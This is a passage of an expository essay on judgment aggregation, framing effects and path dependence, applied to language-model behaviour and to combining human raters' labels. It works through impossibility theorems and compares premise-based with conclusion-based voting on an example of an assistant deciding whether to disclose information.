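Different people saw the two versions, so the experiment did not show anyone contradicting themselves. Gold and List rely on Tversky and Kahneman's view that the same person could answer the two versions differently. This is easier to check with a language model, because a fresh conversation contains no trace of the other version.

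The example does not show that the wording changed the order of anyone's thoughts, but a second case that Gold and List discuss gives some independent evidence of such a change. Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people pairs of gambles with roughly equal expected value. In one pair, the first gamble had an 80% chance of winning $2 and a 20% chance of losing $1, while the second had a 20% chance of winning $9 and an 80% chance of losing 50 cents. People tended to choose the first kind to play but set a higher selling price on the second. In a version run in a casino, 81% of the participants who chose the safer gamble set a higher price on the other one.

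On the path-dependence account, people think first of the chance of winning when they choose between bets, and first of the size of the prize when they price them. Schkade and Johnson recorded how long people looked at each piece of information. Those who reversed their preference spent a larger share of their time on the payoffs when pricing than when choosing. This evidence of a shift in attention fits the account, but it does not show the order in which people considered the propositions.

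### Effects that fade with thought

If people reasoned exactly as the model describes, thinking longer would not remove a framing effect. Once someone has accepted that the certain option is better, priority to the past protects that judgment, and the opposing principle has to give way when it comes up. In *The Logic of Framing*, Den Haan (2015) argues that the evidence contradicts this. In an experiment by Takemura, people had either ten seconds or three minutes to think about the disease problem. With ten seconds, 29 of 41 chose the certain option when they read about lives saved, and 13 of 41 did when they read about deaths. With three minutes, the numbers were 24 and 23.

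Den Haan also cites work by Kühberger in which each description included both the number saved and the number who would die. The framing effect disappeared, and the order of the numbers made no difference. This suggests that the original wordings caused the effect mainly by leaving considerations out. Gold and List's account allows for omissions, since a path can stop early, but then order matters only because it determines which considerations the person never reaches.

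In den Haan's alternative, people reason with defaults, rules of thumb that allow exceptions. Someone who prefers cycling to taking the bus may change their mind when they learn that it is raining. Two defaults can support opposite conclusions without contradicting each other, because either may not apply. A person with consistent beliefs can therefore reach different tentative conclusions depending on which default comes to mind first. They can also withdraw a conclusion after further thought, which would explain why the effect fades.

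List's theorems still hold, but they cover only principles without exceptions, and most moral principles that people state have exceptions. If a model's principles are also defaults that allow exceptions, a verdict that changes with the order of considerations does not prove that its values contradict each other. The model may have stopped reasoning too early. Huang's finding that more reasoning reduced some wording effects is compatible with this, although much of the effect came from a bias towards particular answer words, which has little to do with moral considerations.

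### Probabilities instead of yes and no

A language model assigns a probability to each answer, but the theorems assume that an agent either accepts a proposition or does not. List mentions that one could extend the approach to degrees of belief but does not develop the idea. This extension changes the prediction for the raters' question.

Yes-or-no answers can be inconsistent even when the probabilities behind them are coherent. Suppose a model gives P and Q a probability of 0.70 each, and gives R, which is true exactly when P and Q are both true, a probability of 0.45. These probabilities are coherent because P and Q could both be true in 45% of cases, only P in 25%, only Q in 25% and neither in 5%. But if we record only the more probable answer to each question, we get yes to P, yes to Q and no to R, which is the same contradiction as the raters'.

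Suppose the model answers the questions in sequence, always giving the more probable answer and treating its earlier answers as true. If it has said yes to P, the probability of R rises to 0.45/0.70, or about 0.64, so it also says yes to R. If Q comes next instead, it says yes to Q for the same reason, and R then follows. The model decides to tell the person in four of the six orders and refuses only when R comes first. Under List's rule, the same initial answers lead to telling in only two orders. The results differ because accepting P makes R more likely without implying it, which a yes-or-no model cannot represent.

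If a model's probabilities are coherent, the order of questions matters only because the model commits to the likelier answer at each step. If it instead drew each answer at random according to its probability, the order would not affect how often each combination of answers came up, because the conditional probabilities have the same product in any order.

Real models may not have such graded probabilities. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, asked Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model, pairs of yes-or-no questions in both orders. For 17 of the 18 pairs, the probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and changing which labels stood for yes and no altered several of the results. Treating such a model's dispositions as yes-or-no answers loses little information. But a probability near 1 is weak evidence that the model holds a judgment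 firmly, since changing the labels may reverse it.

### Whether earlier answers bind later ones

If a model followed priority to the past, an answer already in the conversation would rule out later answers that contradict it. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, measured how earlier answers affect later ones in 22 open-weight models of 0.5 to 73 billion parameters. The experiment used pairs of questions about the same thing, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is mainly a hobby. Armstrong inserted "yes" or "no" as the model's own answer to the first question and recorded how this changed the probability of a yes to the second.

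In 21 of the models, the average change was between 0.06 and 0.22, so the first answer influenced the second but did not determine it. The direction of the influence varied. The share of pairs in which a first yes made a second yes more likely ranged from 12% in one model to 100% in another. It can be reasonable for a first yes to make a second yes less likely, since someone who considers chess a sport may be less inclined to call it mainly a hobby. But in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the share rose from 12% to 81% when the system prompt told the model to answer as a helpful assistant instead of as a survey respondent. The relation between the questions was the same under both prompts, so it cannot explain the reversal.

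Armstrong traced most of the effect to a single pattern of internal activity shared across all topics. Removing it left at most 17% of the effect in any model. The effect therefore seems to come largely from having said yes or no, and much less from what the question was about. However, the answer to one question in a pair did not strictly imply the answer to the other, so the experiment doesn't show whether these models would answer consistently if it did. The researchers also wrote the first answers themselves, and models that reason at length before answering may behave differently.

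Simply repeating the previous answer can also produce order effects. In a 1997 Gallup poll that Kang describes, 50% of respondents called Bill Clinton honest when the question about him came first, and 57% did when it followed one about Al Gore. Gore's figure was 68% when he came first and 60% when he came second. Suppose people repeated their previous answer 40% of the time and otherwise answered as if the question had come first. The second-place figures would then be 57% for Clinton and 61% for Gore, close to the real ones, even though no reasoning connected the two questions. Repetition does not fully explain the poll, since it predicts that 30% of people would answer the two questions differently, and only about 22% did. But the example shows that the size of an order effect is weak evidence about its cause.

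### Changing the order and nothing else

Gold and List's account applies only when both presentations pose the same problem, as the two descriptions of the disease programmes do. Rewording often changes the problem itself, as it did in some of the retold Reddit posts. Even logically equivalent wordings can carry different information. In Den Haan's example, a doctor mentions a medicine's mortality rate rather than its success rate, and the patient reasonably takes this as a hint. A model trained on human writing may have learned to pick up on such hints, in which case its changed answer would be a response to evidence. Human moral judgments also shift with order and wording, and Wasson and colleagues consider it unsettled whether models' judgments shift more.

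A cleaner test keeps all the information and changes only the order. Hou and Tang (2026), in *Many Solutions, One Answer*, did this with logic puzzles that have several correct solutions. Six open-weight models solved each puzzle many times and tended to return the same solution each time. Some prompts told the model to consider the items in a particular order, try the values for each in a particular order, and keep the first choice that led to a complete solution. These prompts made the solution reached first by following those orders more common, by 39 to 91 percentage points on abstract puzzles and 27 to 80 points on puzzles in ordinary language. Reversing only the order in which the ordinary-language puzzles listed the possible values moved the answers by 30 to 52 points towards the solution predicted from the new order.

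The search that the prompts described is a form of priority to the past, since each choice stands unless earlier ones rule it out. Order matters so much, even though the rules of the puzzle are consistent, because trying the values in a listed order gives each item an initial disposition towards the first value on its list. Two items can have the same first value when the rules forbid them from sharing one, so the dispositions are inconsistent with the rules and List's theorem applies.

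Without instructions about the order, the models only partly followed such a procedure. When Hou and Tang fitted a mixture of ordered searches and random choice to the answers of five models, the searches accounted for 52% to 80%, depending on the model. The models could usually produce the rarer solutions when an added clue singled them out, so the order affected which solution they gave by default more than which ones they could find. The relevant order also varied by task. For calendar problems, the models defaulted to the earliest available time, and shuffling the presentation did not make their answers more varied.

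These experiments come closest to showing path dependence in language models, but the rules of the puzzles are fixed, so a model can resolve a conflict only by changing the values it assigned. In a moral conflict, the model may instead give up a principle, and none of these experiments tested when a model would do that to keep a verdict.

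## What changes when the judgments come from many people?

A single reasoner can rule out strong path dependence by making its initial judgments consistent, but a group cannot always do this. Its majority judgments can contradict each other even when each member's judgments are consistent, as in the example of the three raters.

### From courtrooms to committees

In *Unpacking the Court* (1986), the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager asked whether judges who each hold a consistent view of the law will still be consistent when they decide together. A contract case shows how they can be inconsistent. The defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. One judge accepts both points, another accepts only that there was a valid contract, and the third accepts only that the defendant broke it. This is the same pattern of votes as the three raters'.

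If the judges vote on each issue and apply the law to the results, the defendant is liable, but if they vote directly on liability, the defendant wins by two votes to one. Kornhauser and Sager (2004), in *The Many as One*, call this the doctrinal paradox. They note that the two methods usually give the same verdict, but when they do not, the choice of method decides the case. Kornhauser and Sager (1993), in *The One and the Many*, had suggested that the judges hold a "metavote" on which method to use, after discussing questions such as whether the outcome or its rationale matters more.

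The philosopher Philip Pettit generalized the problem from courts to any group that has to make connected judgments, and it became known as the discursive dilemma. It can arise even if the group doesn't agree on the rule that connects the judgments. In an example from List's review, a government votes on three propositions: that it can afford a deficit, that it should spend more on health care if it can afford one, and that it should spend more on health care. A third of the members accept all three, a third accept only the first, and a third accept only the second. Majorities therefore accept the first two propositions but reject the extra spending. Raters who disagree about a moral principle as well as about the case could contradict themselves as a group in the same way.

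### Why a better voting rule does not help

Majority voting is only one way to combine judgments, so another rule might seem likely to do better. List and Pettit (2004), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, set out a theorem they had proved two years earlier, which states that no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every combination of views, as long as each person's own judgments are complete and consistent.
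- Collective rationality: the group's judgments are also complete and consistent.
- Anonymity: everyone's judgments count equally, so it makes no difference who holds which view.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and the same pattern of votes has the same effect on every proposition.

The theorem applies to any agenda that contains two unconnected propositions and their conjunction. In the raters' case, the two propositions are P (the right to the information) and Q (no serious harm), and their conjunction is R (telling the person).

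The raters' answers are enough to prove the theorem for three people. Two raters accept P, two accept Q and two accept not-R. Anonymity means only the number of supporters matters, and systematicity means the same number has the same effect for every proposition. The group must therefore accept all three or none. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If the group accepts none, completeness requires it to accept not-P, not-Q and R, which is also a contradiction.

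For a larger odd number of people, we can add pairs in which one person answers yes to everything and the other answers no to everything. For an even number, we can choose views so that half the group accepts R and half rejects it. The group must then accept either both R and not-R, which is inconsistent, or neither, which is incomplete.

### When the group takes its questions in order

A group can treat its vote on each proposition as its initial disposition and then settle the propositions one at a time, letting earlier decisions override later votes that conflict with them. List proved that if a voting rule counts everyone equally and treats each proposition separately and in the same way, it cannot guarantee a complete outcome that doesn't depend on the order for every combination of consistent views.

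This is because any proposition could come first, and the group would then follow its vote on that proposition. If every order led to the same outcome, that outcome would have to match the vote on every proposition. The votes would then be complete and consistent for every combination of views, which List and Pettit's theorem rules out.

Not every combination of views leads to path dependence. The raters' rule allows four consistent sets of answers, so three raters can combine in 64 ways. Majority voting produces a contradiction in only six of these, the six ways of assigning the example's three sets of answers to three people. The share depends on the number of raters and how their views are distributed. If each rater were equally likely to hold any of the four views, the share would approach a quarter as the number of raters grew, because P and Q would both win a majority about a quarter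 of the time and R almost never would.

### Doing what everyone opposes

List adapts an example from Pettit in which the three members of a government vote on whether to increase spending on education, health care and defence, and whether to raise taxes. They all agree that the government can afford any two of the spending increases without a tax rise, but not all three.

| | Education | Health care | Defence | Taxes |
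|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Member 2 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Member 3 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

If the government votes on taxes first, it unanimously rejects a rise. It then approves more money for education and health care, and finally has to refuse more for defence, although two of the three members favour it. If it votes on the three spending increases first, it approves all of them and then has to raise taxes, even though every member opposed a tax rise and had a spending plan that avoided one.

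With the connecting rule fixed, no order could overrule the three raters on an answer they all shared. Nehring, Pivato and Puppe (2013), in *Unanimity Overruled*, explain why the budget case differs. The raters' conflict involves three propositions, so it takes two earlier majority decisions to force the remaining one. Any two majorities share at least one member, who accepts both decisions and therefore what follows from them. The budget conflict involves four propositions, so it takes three earlier decisions to force the last. Three majorities need not share a member, and here nobody supports all three spending increases. They proved that some order can overrule a unanimous judgment, for some combination of views, exactly when the agenda allows a contradiction among four or more propositions that disappears if any one of them is removed.

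If the raters also vote on the connecting rule, their conflict has four propositions too. Earlier decisions can then overrule the rule if it is settled last, even though every rater accepts it.

Choosing a good order helps only sometimes. Deciding on taxes first protects this government, but it would not protect one whose members all wanted more defence spending if one also wanted more for health care, another also wanted more for education, and the third wanted all three increases and a tax rise. Majorities would reject the tax rise and then approve the education and health care increases, so the government would have to turn down the defence increase that everyone wanted. For agendas like this, the results of Nehring and colleagues imply that no order is safe for every combination of views.

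Rankings are easier to manage. Suppose three raters rank four responses, from best to worst, as ABCD, BCDA and CDAB. Majorities prefer D to A, A to B, and B to C. If the group settles those three comparisons first, consistency requires placing D above C, even though every rater prefers C to D. The group can prevent this by comparing one response with all the others, then another with all that remain, and so on. The final ranking may still depend on which response the group starts with, but it will never contradict a unanimous preference.

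### Manipulating the outcome

Whoever sets the order has the same power over the budget as over the disclosure case. A politician who wants more defence spending would put taxes last, and one who opposes it would put defence last.

Fixing the order in advance removes this power, but List shows that members may still gain by voting insincerely. If the members vote on taxes first and defence last, member 3 can vote against the increase for health care despite favouring it. If that increase fails, the government can spend more on defence without raising taxes, and member 3 gains if defence matters more to them than health care. Rater 3 can do something similar. When the group settles P and Q before R, the assistant tells the person, which rater 3 opposes. Rater 3 could reverse the majority on Q and keep the assistant silent by falsely claiming that telling the person would do serious harm.

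List proved that nobody can gain in this way if the outcome is the same in every order, an extra vote for a proposition never counts against it, and people never prefer an outcome further from their own views. Path dependence does not guarantee that someone can gain, though, because there may be no single person whose vote changes the result. One rater among thousands will rarely have that much influence, but a coordinated group might.

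Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, warns that people could also manipulate a society's aggregate values to bias AI systems that follow those values. If they did this by changing what people think, a search for dishonest labels would find nothing, because the raters would be sincere.

### Three ways out

List considers what happens if a group gives up a complete outcome, equal weight for its members, or the requirement to handle every combination of views. (Settling the principles first and deriving the verdicts from them is a different solution, which gives up systematicity.)

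A group that can leave some propositions undecided can require unanimity or a large majority before it accepts any of them. Let k be the size of the largest set of propositions on the agenda that is contradictory but becomes consistent if any one of them is removed. List's review shows that the group's judgments are guaranteed to be consistent if each accepted proposition needs the support of more than (k − 1)/k of the members. At least one member must then support all of any k accepted propositions, and that member's views are consistent. For the raters, k is three, so more than two thirds of them would have to agree. If they also vote on the rule, k is four, and more than three quarters would have to agree.

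A developer who took this approach would train only on labels with that much agreement. With three raters, this means unanimity, and the disclosure case would provide no labels for P, Q or R. List warns of stalemate in committees. A committee can leave a disputed question open, but a model that received no training on it would probably still answer when a user asked, drawing on other parts of its training.

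Requiring a large majority short of unanimity can also produce weak path dependence. Suppose that eight of ten raters accept P, eight accept Q, and six accept both. With a threshold of two thirds, P and Q pass, but R, which they jointly imply, does not. The group therefore accepts R if it considers R last, but leaves R open if it considers R first.

Giving up equal weight can mean letting one person decide everything, which List calls dictatorship. A developer might have a single expert label every example or treat one person's written policy as final. The results are consistent only if the dictator is consistent, so giving the job to another language model would not be enough, because models' own judgments often conflict. Giving some people extra votes would not be enough either, because Pauly and van Hees proved that if a group drops anonymity but keeps the other three conditions, only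 dictatorships remain.

Some people's judgments may deserve more weight for reasons other than consistency. Baum and Slavkovik (2025) suggest in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that a doctor's judgment might deserve priority in a triage system, and that a personal device might follow its owner's moral views over everyone else's. But dividing authority by question can bring the contradiction back. If a lawyer decides P, a doctor decides Q and an editor decides R, their answers may be yes, yes and no.

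The group can also avoid the problem if its raters can be lined up in a single order so that, for every proposition, all those who accept it stand on one side of all those who reject it. List calls this unidimensional alignment. If the number of raters is odd, the middle rater agrees with the majority on every proposition, so the majority judgments are consistent whenever that rater's are.

The three raters cannot line up in this way, because each disagrees with both of the others on one question and so would have to stand at one of the line's two ends. If rater 3 also rejected Q, the order 1, 2, 3 would work, and the majority answer to each question would match rater 2's. Rater 2 holds that the person has a right to the information but that telling them would do serious harm, so the assistant should not tell.

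Such an alignment might arise naturally if raters differ mainly in how cautious they are, and a developer could check for it when the same people have answered all the questions. The developer could also create it by excluding raters who don't fit, but that would achieve consistency by leaving out views the model may have been meant to reflect. Discussion might align raters' views without excluding anyone, but *Unpacking the Court* describes how deliberation among judges can pressure them to drop unusual ideas, including correct ones.

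### How closely training resembles a vote

The theorems concern yes-or-no judgments on propositions, whereas preference training typically turns raters' choices between responses into numerical scores. Baum and Slavkovik still regard such training as implicit collective choice, because the developer has to decide whose judgments count, how to represent them and how to combine them. They argue that collecting human feedback moves the moral decisions into these design choices instead of avoiding them. Their argument is sound, but it neither requires nor shows that training meets the conditions of the theorems.

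Graded judgments avoid part of the problem. If we average the three raters' answers as probabilities, P and Q each get two thirds and R gets one third, and these probabilities are coherent. As with a single model's probabilities, the contradiction returns only if we replace each probability with the more probable answer.

Scores also prevent some conflicts. If three raters rank three responses as ABC, BCA and CAB, majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. Fitting scores to all the comparisons at once, with equal weight, would give the three responses the same score, whatever order the comparisons came in.

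But the raters' disagreement about disclosure involves three separate prompts, about the right, the harm and the decision to tell. "Yes" can score higher on the first two and "no" on the last without any cycle, so the contradiction remains.

A developer might also have different people label different questions. If the developer picked one of the three raters at random for each question, the labels for P, Q and R would contradict one another about 48% of the time. If rater 3 also rejected Q, the raters would be aligned and their majority judgments consistent, but the randomly assigned labels would still conflict about 41% of the time. Alignment guarantees consistency only for the majority judgments, so a developer who relied on it would need several labels for each question.

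The analogy is weakest on reasons, because the doctrinal paradox requires votes on P and Q as well as R, and a rater who picks the better response records only a verdict. If the raters judge only whether the assistant should tell, the majority says no and the labels contain no contradiction. But the model may have learned in pretraining that the person has a right to the information and that telling them would harm nobody. List and Pettit's theorem does not cover a conflict between what a model learned from raters and what it learned elsewhere. List's results on order do apply if the model settles its questions one at a time, because they require only that its dispositions be inconsistent, whatever the source.

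Verdicts also don't show how raters weighed their reasons. Baum and Slavkovik discuss whether a moderation system should remove the war photograph known as "Napalm Girl". Leaving it up conflicts with a norm against showing naked children, but it preserves access to a historical document in the public domain. A rule that requires at least two considerations in an option's favour allows the system only to leave the photograph up. A rule that rules out any option that faces an objection allows neither choice. Two raters who use different rules could give the same verdict on this photograph and disagree about the next one.

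It is also debatable whether a group's verdict always has to fit its members' reasons. Kornhauser and Sager distinguish judgments, which are measured against an outside standard, from preferences, on which each person has the final say. In their example, three friends choose between a bistro and a rib restaurant. Patricia chooses the bistro and Lisa the rib restaurant, each for the food. Jane agrees with Lisa about the food but chooses the bistro because it is closer. Most of the friends think food quality should decide, and most think the rib restaurant has better food, yet most want to go to the bistro. Kornhauser and Sager conclude that they should go to the bistro.

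By the same reasoning, a developer can pool raters' tastes in tone or length without asking for their reasons. But whether someone has a right to information is a matter of judgment, and if the group's verdict contradicts its reasons, at least one of its answers must be wrong. When raters only pick the better response, their choices can reflect both taste and judgment, and the label does not record how much of each.

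## Is it better to settle the principles first or the verdicts first?

A group can avoid contradicting itself by voting on only some of its questions. Under the premise-based procedure, it votes on the reasons, or premises, and derives the verdict from the results. Under the conclusion-based procedure, it votes only on the verdict and takes no position on the reasons. Premises include general principles as well as claims about the particular case, such as the claim that telling someone will do harm.

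By two votes to one each time, the three raters accept P (the person has a right to the information), accept Q (telling them will seriously harm no one), and reject R (the assistant should tell them). Under the premise-based procedure, the group accepts P and Q and therefore R, so the assistant tells the person. Under the conclusion-based procedure, the group rejects R, so the assistant stays silent. The agreed rule then implies that P and Q are not both true, but the group has not decided which one is false. A committee could leave this undecided, but it must be settled for a model that will face similar requests later.

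Large electorates can also split in this way. *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* (List 2002) cites a study of three related environmental propositions on California's 1990 ballot. Fewer than 6% of the sampled voters supported the winning combination of results. If a further decision had required exactly that combination, voting premise by premise would have approved it, while a direct vote would presumably have rejected it.

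### Putting principles first does not fix the order

In List's model of sequential decisions, the premise-based procedure corresponds to all the paths on which the premises come before the conclusion. There are two such paths for the three raters, and both lead to telling.

The premises-first paths reach the same result here only because P and Q are compatible. In the national service example, the person considers a claim about freedom, a claim about crime, and two rules by which those claims imply opposite verdicts. These four premises cannot all be true, so the person has to reject whichever comes last. Of the 24 possible orders, 12 lead to the verdict that national service is justifiable and 12 to the opposite verdict. Even when the person settles the principles first, the verdict still depends on the order in which they settle them.

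The result can also depend on what the group counts as a premise. Suppose the person has a right to the information (P) exactly when they are a close relative of the patient or have the patient's permission. Rater 1 thinks they are a close relative without permission, rater 2 thinks they have permission but are not a close relative, and rater 3 thinks they are neither a close relative nor have permission. If the group votes directly on P, it accepts P by two votes to one. If it votes separately on kinship and permission, it rejects each by two votes to one and concludes that the person has no right to the information. The assistant then stays silent, even though the group followed the premise-based procedure both times.

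Bovens and Rabinowicz describe this instability in *Democracy and Argument* and leave open how serious it is. The conclusion-based procedure avoids it, because the group votes on the same verdict however finely someone divides the reasons. But only the verdict is stable, since the procedure leaves the reasons unsettled.

### How often each procedure gives the right verdict

If R has a right answer, we can compare how often the two procedures reach it. *Democratic answers to complex questions* (Bovens and Rabinowicz, 2006) makes this comparison using Condorcet's jury theorem. The theorem applies when an odd number of people vote independently on a yes-or-no question and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right. The majority is then right more often than any one voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

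Suppose three raters are each right about each of two premises, P and Q, 70% of the time. Their errors are independent across raters and premises, and each rater accepts R if and only if they accept both P and Q. The majority is right about a given premise when all three raters or exactly two of them are right, which has probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784.

Under the premise-based procedure, the chance of a correct verdict depends on which premises are true:

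- If both are true, the group must be right about both: 0.784² = 0.615.
- If only one is true, the group is wrong about R only if it accepts both: 1 − 0.784 × 0.216 = 0.831.
- If neither is true, the group is wrong about R only if it is wrong about both: 1 − 0.216² = 0.953.

Under the conclusion-based procedure, one rater is right about R with probability 0.7² = 0.49 if both premises are true, 1 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.79 if one is, and 1 − 0.3² = 0.91 if neither is. If this probability is r, a majority of three raters is right with probability r³ + 3r²(1 − r).

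| Which premises are true | One rater right about R | Premise-based group | Conclusion-based group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 49.0% | 61.5% | 48.5% |
| Only one | 79.0% | 83.1% | 88.6% |
| Neither | 91.0% | 95.3% | 97.7% |
| Average, if all four combinations are equally likely | 74.5% | 80.7% | 80.9% |

(The middle case counts twice in the average, because either premise could be the true one.)

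The averages are close because the procedures give different verdicts only when the votes split as the three raters' did, which happens about 6.6% of the time under these assumptions. In that case, two raters have accepted P and one has rejected it. Since they are equally reliable, one acceptance cancels the rejection, leaving P with a 70% chance of being true, as if a single rater had accepted it. Q also has a 70% chance, so the chance that both are true, and that the assistant should tell, is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. The two verdicts are therefore almost equally likely to be right, and accuracy alone gives little reason to prefer either.

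The two groups also differ in how often they make each kind of mistake. The premise-based group wrongly tells in 9.6% of all cases and wrongly withholds in another 9.6%. The conclusion-based group wrongly tells in 6.3% and wrongly withholds in 12.9%. Miyashita proved in *Premise-based vs conclusion-based collective choice* (2021) that this pattern holds generally. When a verdict requires several reasons to all hold, the premise-based procedure gives a yes whenever the conclusion-based one does, under any voting rule in which extra support never counts against a proposition. If any one reason is enough, the premise-based procedure gives a no whenever the conclusion-based one does. A developer who considers leaking private information worse than an unnecessary refusal therefore has a reason to use the conclusion-based procedure in cases like this one.

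### More raters and likelier premises

The near tie also depends on how often the premises are true. The premise-based procedure is ahead by 3.8 percentage points if each premise is true 70% of the time, but behind by 2.3 points if each is true 30% of the time. Bovens and Rabinowicz found that the conclusion-based procedure does best when the group is small, its members are not very competent, and the premises are seldom true. In those conditions R is usually false, and raters often correctly reject it even when they are wrong about one of the premises.

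Adding raters changes the comparison more. With 11 raters who are each right 70% of the time, and all four combinations of true and false premises equally likely, the premise-based procedure is right 92.5% of the time and the conclusion-based one 86.1%. The premise-based procedure's lead comes from the cases in which both premises are true, where it is right 85.0% of the time and the conclusion-based procedure 47.3%. In the other cases, the conclusion-based procedure is still more accurate.

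*The probability of inconsistencies in complex collective decisions* (List, 2005) shows how competent raters must be for adding more of them to improve the conclusion-based verdict. When both premises are true, a rater is right about R only if they are right about both. The chance of that exceeds one half only if they are right about each premise more than about 70.7% of the time (the square root of one half). Raters who are right 70% of the time fall just short, so adding more of them worsens the verdict, which would be right about 42% of the time with 101 raters and 26% with 1,001. The threshold rises to about 79% for three premises and 84% for four, and approaches 100% as the number of premises grows.

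A developer with thousands of raters may still be in the small-group case, because group size here means the number of people who judge each question. With three labels per question, the figures in the table apply regardless of the total number of raters.

The results also depend on independence, both between a rater's judgments of the two premises and between raters. List notes that if each rater is either right about both premises or wrong about both, the two procedures always agree. Bovens and Rabinowicz point out that the jury theorem still holds when voters share some influence, but not when that influence is overwhelming. Several copies of one language model would probably make many of the same mistakes, so using them as raters would improve accuracy less than these formulas predict.

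### Being right for the right reasons

A group can reach the correct verdict for the wrong reasons. Suppose the person has a right to the information but telling them would do serious harm. If the group wrongly concludes that the person has no such right and that telling them would not do serious harm, it will still correctly decide that the assistant should not tell them.

Bovens and Rabinowicz prove that if we count only verdicts that the group reaches without such a mistake, the premise-based procedure is always at least as good. The conclusion-based procedure succeeds in this sense only if a majority of the raters are each right about both premises. That majority would also carry the votes on P and Q, so the premise-based procedure would succeed too. But the premise-based procedure can also succeed when different majorities are right about P and about Q. With three raters who are right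 70% of the time, the premise-based procedure succeeds 61.5% of the time and the conclusion-based procedure 48.5%, whichever premises are true.

The raters' split shows why this standard matters. Given their votes and the assumptions above, each consistent set of answers has the following chance of being correct.

| Answers to P, Q, R | Chance that all three are correct |
|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | 49% |
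| yes, no, no | 21% |
| no, yes, no | 21% |
| no, no, no | 9% |

The probability that the assistant should withhold the information is 51%, but that total is spread over three sets of answers that give different reasons. A developer who needs only a verdict should very slightly prefer withholding it, while one who also needs the reasons should clearly prefer the set of answers "yes, yes, yes".

Bovens and Rabinowicz acknowledge that not everyone cares about the reasons. On one philosophical account, a true belief counts as knowledge if it comes from a reliable method, and the conclusion-based procedure is sometimes the more reliable one. This seems a good reply for a single decision that nobody will revisit. It is weaker for a model that will apply what it learned to other cases, because a mistaken reason that happened to lead to the right answer once may lead to the wrong one next time.

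### When everyone agrees on the verdict

The premise-based procedure can overrule a verdict that everyone accepts. In *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason*, List imagines three legislators who all want to protect a natural habitat, one for scientific reasons, one for religious reasons and one for economic reasons. Any one of these would be enough. But if the legislators vote on each reason separately, each reason loses by two votes to one, and the habitat gets no protection. Similarly, three raters might all want an assistant to refuse a request, one because it is illegal, one because it is dangerous and one because it invades someone's privacy. If the developer took a majority vote on each ground, the assistant would comply.

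The same thing can happen in the disclosure case if the raters also vote on the connecting rule. Suppose rater 1 still accepts P and Q but now thinks they are not enough, because the information may be inaccurate.

| | P (right) | Q (no serious harm) | Rule | R (tell) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Rater 2 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Rater 3 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

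All three raters now oppose telling. But if the group votes on P, Q and the rule as its premises, it accepts each by two votes to one and has to conclude that the assistant should tell.

Dietrich and Mongin (2010), in *The premiss-based approach to judgment aggregation*, worked out when a group can avoid such results. They required it to settle each premise by looking only at people's judgments on that premise, and to keep every unanimous judgment, including those on the verdicts. For a group of three or more that must answer every question consistently, they proved that only a dictatorship over the premises meets both requirements exactly when three conditions hold:

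- Some contradiction on the agenda includes at least three premises, and removing any one of its propositions makes the rest consistent.
- Some contradiction of this kind becomes consistent if we reverse two of the premises in it.
- A chain of implications connects every premise to every other, where each step may rely on further propositions from the agenda.

When the rule is fixed and P and Q are the only premises, the first and third conditions fail. Ordinary majority voting on the premises then respects unanimous verdicts, because any two majorities share at least one member.

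When the rule is also a premise, all three conditions hold. P, Q and the rule together determine the verdict, so a person who dictates all three premises also dictates the verdict. Unless one person does so, voting separately on the three premises cannot guarantee that a unanimous verdict will stand.

The group can escape this result by no longer treating the rule as a premise. In the last table, it could keep P, Q and the unanimous refusal, and give up the rule. Dietrich and Mongin consider this a plausible choice for a court, and note that British and American common law allows judges to revise their understanding of a doctrine in light of the case. The drawback is that the premises no longer settle every verdict in advance.

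Dietrich and Mongin also doubt that the classical reading of "exactly when" captures what a legal rule means. Reading the rule as a claim about what would follow if the premises were true weakens some of the logical connections, which allows some non-dictatorial procedures. But they show that plausible ones, such as majority voting on the premises, can still fail.

### The moral case for principles first

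People usually expect someone who makes a decision to be able to give reasons for it and to apply those reasons consistently. List describes an account of democracy that extends both expectations to groups. On this account, majority support for a policy is not enough, because it might come from a passing mood or lack justification. The group should also decide on its reasons, and all its decisions should be consistent with one another.

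Settling the principles first helps a model in practice because principles cover cases that nobody has labelled. If the raters have settled that a person has a right to their records and that only serious harm overrides it, the model has guidance for a new request that involves a different kind of harm. A verdict on an earlier request would give it much less guidance.

Settled principles are also open to inspection. Bovens and Rabinowicz note that citizens can contest a decision by challenging its premises if the group has made those premises public. Users and auditors could challenge a model's published principles in the same way, though they would still need to check that the model follows them.

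Voting on the premises may also keep irrelevant considerations out. In a vote on the verdict, a rater who dislikes the person asking can vote against telling them without explaining why. To have the same effect in a vote on the premises, the rater would have to claim that the person has no right to the information or that telling them would do harm. Some raters might make such a claim dishonestly, as rater 3 could to keep the assistant silent. Voting on the verdict avoids this temptation, which Bovens and Rabinowicz count as an advantage.

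### The moral case for verdicts first

People often agree about what to do without agreeing why. List gives the example of human rights, which people with very different philosophical views support. If a state declared that these rights came from one source, it would alienate citizens who support them for other reasons, for no clear gain. Similarly, raters who all want an assistant to refuse a request don't need to agree on a moral theory first, and asking them to settle one could turn their agreement into a dispute.

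A firm verdict can also expose a bad principle. Rater 1's worry about inaccurate information suggests that the rule left something out. If the group settles the rule first and never reconsiders it, the omission will affect every case the rule covers. When people are more confident about a verdict than about the principle that contradicts it, they have good reason to revise the principle. In the method of reflective equilibrium, people can revise either principles or verdicts to fit the other.

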